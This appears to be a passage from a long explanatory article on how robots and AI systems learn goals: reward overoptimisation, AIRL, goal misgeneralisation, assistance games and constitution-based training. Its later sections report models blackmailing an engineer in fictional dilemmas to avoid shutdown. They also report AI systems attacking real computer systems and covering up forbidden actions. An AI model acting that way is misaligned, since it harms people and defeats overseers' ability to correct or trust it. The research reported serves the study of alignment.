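| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
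| Gentle search with the learned reward | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search with the learned reward | 504 | 216 | 436 |

With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the cloned policy always did. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Yet this learned reward was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, at 97 percent. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to 55 pairs of clips that the person couldn't tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs when they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they left out those 55. A planner chooses among very similar plans, so it needs the close comparisons that people find hardest. But on a third task, approaching a window handle and opening the window, search helped at every number of labels.

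Bakshi and Bose also prove how wrong a planner's expectations can be. Let σ be the spread of the reward's errors across the candidate plans. If the planner keeps the best k of N plans, then

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ √(N/k − 1)

For the single best of 256 plans, the square root is about 16. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the top one is usually about 2.8 standard deviations above average, so a gain is guaranteed only if σ is below 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging over the best 64 plans instead reduces the predicted gain to 1.27 standard deviations, but it also reduces the square root to 1.73. A gain is then guaranteed if σ is below 0.73 standard deviations, a limit about four times as high.

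Only the learned reward's errors on the planner's own candidates matter. The reward trained on 500 drawer labels ranked 88 percent of held-out comparisons correctly, but its correlation with the true return across the candidates was only 0.07.

### What the remedies achieve

The usual precaution is to keep the agent close to its starting behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward at any given KL distance was no higher than without the penalty. Either method helps only if developers know where to stop. Bakshi and Bose set the strength of the search by checking the learned reward on 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, ranked by true return. The three hard-search results in the table then improved to 840, 852 and 959. This was the safest remedy they tested, but on these tasks the robot would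 still have done better by following the cloned policy without searching.

An **ensemble** trains several reward networks and lowers a plan's score where they disagree. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, this raised the return of hard search from 504 to 801. It made little difference with human labels, and the plate result fell slightly, from 436 to 406. Networks trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

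Retraining the learned reward on the agent's own behaviour addresses the lack of data from the situations the agent ends up in. When Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own attempts, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding an ensemble raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation adds βd log k to the gold reward. At the original peak, where R = βd, four rounds would multiply the gain by about 2.4. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up from round to round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies. Its method instead updates the reward model continually, using the language model's internal states.

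Wang, Du and colleagues checked a random sample of responses by replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward, and subtracted a penalty when the proxy reward was too high. Rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks. When the share of checked responses rose from 2 to 20 percent and the average penalty stayed constant, judges preferred the trained model's answers about four percentage points more often.

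All these remedies depend on an independent source of judgement. When the person who had supplied the drawer labels also ranked the planner's candidates, the robot relied too much on the learned reward and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. When a second person ranked them, the robot searched very little and opened the drawer every time.

### Why a recovered advantage can mislead in a changed building

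A reward may also fail because the world has changed, even if nobody optimises it any harder. Diffusion policies and many other methods recover the **soft advantage**, which measures how much better an action is than the soft value of the state. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

A is the true reward plus shaping with V as the potential, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal in the original building. But the average E[V(s′)] depends on where each action led in that building, so if we store A as a function of state and action, the stored values also depend on the old floor plan.

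Suppose a robot stands at a junction. The exit is two steps away through the cell on the left, or four steps away by the route on the right. The reward is 1 for entering the exit, γ is 0.9, and the temperature is close to zero. The values are 1 in the left cell, 0.9 at the junction and 0.81 in the first cell on the right. Now somebody builds a wall between the left cell and the exit. A robot in the left cell can push against the wall or go back and take the route on the right.

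| Return from the left cell | Push against the wall forever | Take the long way round |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.66 |
| Stored advantage | 0 | −0.34 |
| Shaped reward computed from the actual next state | −1 | −0.34 |

The step towards the exit has a stored advantage of zero because it used to be the best action, and it still earns zero now that it leads nowhere. Turning back earns −0.19 and going right at the junction earns −0.17, so the robot pushes against the wall forever. In the last row, the potentials are the same, but the reward uses the state the robot actually reaches. The shaping then cancels and the robot goes around the wall, so the harm comes from storing the old next state rather than from shaping itself.

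### AIRL and rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) set out to remove this dependence in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL. The simplest version applies Finn and colleagues' discriminator to single steps:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

When training is complete, f equals the log of the expert's policy, which at a temperature of 1 is the soft advantage. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

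f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g takes only the current state as input, so it can't encode where an action leads. The network h learns the shaping instead. After training, the developer discards h and uses g as the reward for a new agent. In the example, g would be high at the exit and equally low everywhere else, and a robot trained on it in the altered building would take the long way round.

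During AIRL training, the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). This reward includes a version of the repair from the door example, applied to actions. In that example, the expert leaves the door on one of its eight steps, so an agent that always waits would earn log(7/8), or −0.13, per step, while one that leaves as often as the expert would earn zero.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the true value plus a constant, if the expert is soft-optimal, each action has only one possible outcome, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is **decomposable**. In a decomposable environment, the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state determines both functions up to a constant. A chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square is not decomposable, because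 we could add 1 to the first function on black squares and subtract 1 from the second on white squares without changing any of the sums. The board would be decomposable if the robot could also stay where it is.

They also prove the converse, that a reward which leads to the right behaviour under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state. This rules out goals about the actions themselves, such as using little force, unless the state records those actions.

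In their tests, agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally or nearly so after large changes to the environment, while methods that ignored shaping failed. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to actions that last several steps and also reports successful transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the condition that the true reward depends only on the state. This condition is hard to check because people use inverse reinforcement learning when they do not know the reward.

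### When the reward is right and the agent still learns another goal

Even with a correct reward, an agent may learn to pursue a different goal. The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

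In **goal misgeneralisation**, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment, a training method that guarantees only optimal behaviour there may produce an agent that pursues either goal elsewhere. This resembles the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, except that here the developer knows the reward but not which goal the agent has learned.

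Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

- An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent still tended to collect all of them before it opened the remaining chests.

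More varied training helped. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in the cheese maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region during training. Developers also have to know which features to vary separately. If they trained an agent only on yellow lines, for example, they would not have decided whether the colour or the shape was the goal.

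Researchers disagree about how much these examples imply about more capable systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that known cases are mild and that many depend on very simple systems, whereas any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. This criticism of the examples is fair, but a model's ability to describe the intended goal doesn't establish that training has made it act on that goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate how a model can draw the wrong lesson from training. Researchers are also trying to predict how learned goals will generalise. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains maze agents to pursue objects of a certain colour and shape, sometimes switching to a new object partway through training, and examines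 which features they pursue in unfamiliar mazes.

### Telling a recovered goal from a good imitation

A robot that has recovered the expert's goal and one that has only learned to imitate the expert may behave identically in the original environment. An experiment can distinguish them only if it changes the conditions so that copying the expert achieves the goal slowly or not at all.

| Change | Imitation | Recovered goal |
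|---|---|---|
| The door is open from the start | Waits eight steps | Walks straight through |
| A wall blocks the usual route | Pushes against the wall | Finds another route |
| The target object has moved | Goes to its old position | Goes to the object |

The last change is a fair test only if the object's position also varied in some of the demonstrations. Otherwise the demonstrations fit both goals equally well.

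Experimenters should freeze the learned reward and train a new agent on it in the changed environment. If they tested the old agent instead, a failure might come from goal misgeneralisation in the agent rather than a fault in the reward. They should score the new agent by the true reward, which the learning method never sees, and compare its score with those of a cloned policy and an agent trained on the true reward. They should repeat the test with increasing amounts of search or training, since a reward that works for a weak optimiser may fail for a strong one.

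Fu and colleagues carried out the central part of this experiment for AIRL when they trained agents on its rewards under new dynamics. The newer denoising methods have not been tested this way. Chen and colleagues trained agents on LFIRL's rewards but evaluated them in the original environments. The EnergyFlow experiments in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* used unfamiliar object positions to test the imitating policy, not new agents trained on its energy.

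## Whether human choice can or should be removed

Some robotics researchers see an agent's dependence on people as a limitation to overcome, while many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, see it as a safeguard. Wang and colleagues hoped that later versions of DOG would not need a person to supply the goal, because training can hardly cover every goal in advance. A household robot, for example, may have to vacuum, cook and adapt to its owners' changing preferences. They imagine a robot nanny that first learns the layout of a house. Its owner could then ask for "clean, tidy" rooms, and a model that matches images to text would rate how well the robot's camera view fits those words.

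The owner in this example doesn't have to write a formula but still decides what the robot should do. Alignment researchers worry about a machine pursuing a goal that was written down once and is never corrected, and few of them would object to this arrangement. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that we gave it the purpose we really want.

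### What people still choose

Every family of methods leaves some decisions to people, and those decisions affect the goal.

| Source of the goal | What a person chooses | An example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supplied after training | The formula, its weights and the recordings | "Stay away from the fire" sends the robot into a corner |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Whose behaviour counts as expert, and the features | Without an "any mud" feature, the model misjudges how much the expert dislikes getting dirty |
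| Denoised demonstrations | The expert, the temperature and the noise level | Raising the temperature tenfold makes the same recorded speeds imply ten times the cost |
| Two diffusion models | The expert and the baseline | A baseline that avoids mud more than the expert does produces a reward for mud |
| Human comparisons | The raters, the question put to them and the clips they see | Raters of Enduro rewarded progress towards overtaking, which the score ignored |
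| Self-generated goals | The outer criterion, and what the agent can observe | A robot whose discriminator sees only x has no reason to learn to move up and down |

How much of a goal function is learned is therefore a matter of degree. One way to judge this is to ask what would change if the data came from somebody else. A goal energy that a user types in wouldn't change. In the mud example, a different walker would change only the penalty of 1.06 per muddy step, because the designer had already decided that only mud mattered. A reward network fitted to thousands of comparisons could change in many more ways, though its developers would still have chosen the raters and the question.

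Computers can make some of these choices too. A program could try several baselines and keep the one that gives the best results, but somebody has to define "best". In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten faults in a language model, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. However, the experimenters used public benchmarks, built by people, to define deception and to measure whether a method had reduced it. They chose the ten faults partly because benchmarks for them existed.

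Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a method that infers a person's goals needs an assumption about that person's mistakes. The choice of that assumption, at least, cannot come from the data.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues want the agent to treat its goal as unknown. They point out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward it infers from a person. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. They therefore define a game, now usually called an **assistance game**, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the same reward:

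R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

Suppose the maze robot is carrying a parcel that its user wants delivered either to the exit or to the top-left corner. The robot gives the exit a probability of 0.7. A correct delivery is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth −1, and answering a question is worth −0.1.

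| Robot's choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Go to the exit | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Go to the corner | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| Ask, then go where the user says | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

The robot asks, although nobody programmed it to, because its reward depends on something only the user knows. In general, if the robot's best guess has probability p and asking a question reduces its reward by c, asking is better when c < 2(1 − p). A robot that is 97 percent sure would go straight to the exit, because asking would reduce its reward by 0.1 and gain only 0.06. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that can learn nothing more should act on its average estimate of θ.

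People should also behave differently when a robot is learning from them. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 but signals their preferences more clearly, which raises the value of the robot's output by 4.1.

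Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator performs the task as well as possible, but performing it that way is a poor way to teach. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, a robot using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. In one case, the expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration visited both rewarding areas.

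### Objections to assistance games

The parcel robot benefits from asking its user only if it correctly judges how reliable the user's answers are. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the robot trusts every answer. Its average reward is then 0.1, less than the 0.4 it would get by going straight to the exit. A robot that knew how unreliable the user was would not ask, because neither answer would change its plan.

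The designer also chooses which goals the robot considers possible. If the designer left out the bottom-right corner and the user wants the parcel there, the robot will never take it there. Further evidence may only make the robot more confident in one of the two wrong places, and once it is confident, it stops asking.

The game's definition also requires that the human know θ from the start and that θ never change, so it doesn't fit someone who is undecided or who later changes their mind. It includes only one human, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing aims as a possible extension. They also acknowledge that their optimal solutions require both players to follow an agreed policy, which is not feasible with real people.

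Assistance games still depend on human choices, because people must choose the prior probabilities and the model of the user. This is an improvement over a fixed reward if the robot can correct errors in its estimate of the reward parameters θ as it goes along. It cannot correct errors in the model of the user in the same way, because it uses that model to interpret everything the user does.

### A written reward as evidence

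In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same idea to designers who do write a reward. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. In one of the paper's two approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward. It then treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations and infers the true reward from them.

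Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps that contain dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later meets lava. The robot would have behaved the same on those maps whether its reward included a large penalty for lava, no penalty or even a bonus, so the written reward is no evidence about lava. Suppose the robot considers values of −10, 0 and 10 for crossing a lava cell equally likely, and crossing one would save time worth 2. The average value is zero, so a robot that maximised its average return would cross. To make use of the uncertainty, the robot in the paper plans for the worst plausible reward, which is −10 here, and goes around.

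With this method, the robot reliably avoided lava on simple simulated maps where it could identify each type of terrain. The method also helped when the robot received only raw sensor readings and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could misclassify a lava cell as a target.

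A cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. The designer also has to choose a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan looks worst, even though it makes no difference to a robot that maximises its average return. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure and that the designer makes no systematic errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which would bring the method close to an assistance game.

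### Testing assistance games at a larger scale

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved a cooking task with several possible recipes. In its solution, the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient that might mislead the robot. According to the paper, the methods were still far from handling the real world.

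*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. Both earn 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

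A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a separate search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. The table compares AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, with both working alongside a simulated person.

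| Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

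The assistant still depended on a model of the person, which Laidlaw and colleagues built from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted human actions badly and built houses much faster than real people do. The best model combined imitation with planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare assistance games with learning a reward from human judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance games work better. The researchers also wrote the scoring rule themselves, and could check each block against a correct plan for the house. For language models, they propose that a second model judge whether the assistant completed the user's task. They argue this would discourage deception, since fooling the user would not fool the judge. But the assistant would then be optimising against a learned judge, which can have exploitable errors.

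### Purposes written in prose

As of 2026, some language model developers write a model's purpose in prose and then train the model to follow it. Anthropic's document, called a constitution, describes how its model Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of teaching the constitution to Claude. They started from the finding that Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

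They attribute the fault mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model used tools on its own. They think that in this unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned about AI from existing text, including science fiction. They gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas.

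| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, yet it worked best and also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. Training on cases that resembled the test mostly improved results on the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides the fault without removing its cause.

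They also tried using the reward model from their human-feedback training to choose the examples. This worked even worse than the selection that gave 15 percent. They attribute the result to the reward model's poor judgement of such situations.

In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent after training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related test, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

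People wrote the constitution, but Claude did most of the work of turning it into training data. It drafted the users' dilemmas, answered them, and rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The misbehaviour rate was about 1 percent with the rewriting and 19 percent without it. The result therefore depends heavily on how one model interprets the constitution, and any misreading would carry over into the next model's training. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the fault they were trying to remove.

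The paper lists further limits. Most experiments used smaller models, the tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, and the methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

A later assessment from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His assessment is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training barely carried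 over, but it suggests that the methods that worked on older models in 2026 have not solved the problem for newer ones.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The case for removing human choice would be stronger if robots that set their own goals proved useful to people who had no part in designing them. Researchers could put such robots in varied homes for several months, alongside equally capable robots that take instructions and corrections. They should also vary the outer criterion. If small changes to it made the robots much less useful, their usefulness would still depend mostly on the designers' choice of criterion.

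Researchers could extend the Minecraft experiment to test the value of continued human input. Two assistants would use the same network, but one would keep updating its estimate of the house while the other would stop updating after the first few minutes. Halfway through, some users would receive a new plan. The case for keeping people involved would be stronger if the first assistant did much better and its lead did not shrink as the network's predictions improved.

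When an agent's purpose is written in prose, the most informative test would use dilemmas that outsiders write after training ends, in settings the training data did not cover. If current models trained on reasons did much better on these dilemmas than models trained on examples, developers could rely more on a written document and less on anticipating each situation.

None of these tests would settle whether people should keep the final say. A robot that chose its own goals well for a year might still choose badly later, and its owners would then need a way to correct it.
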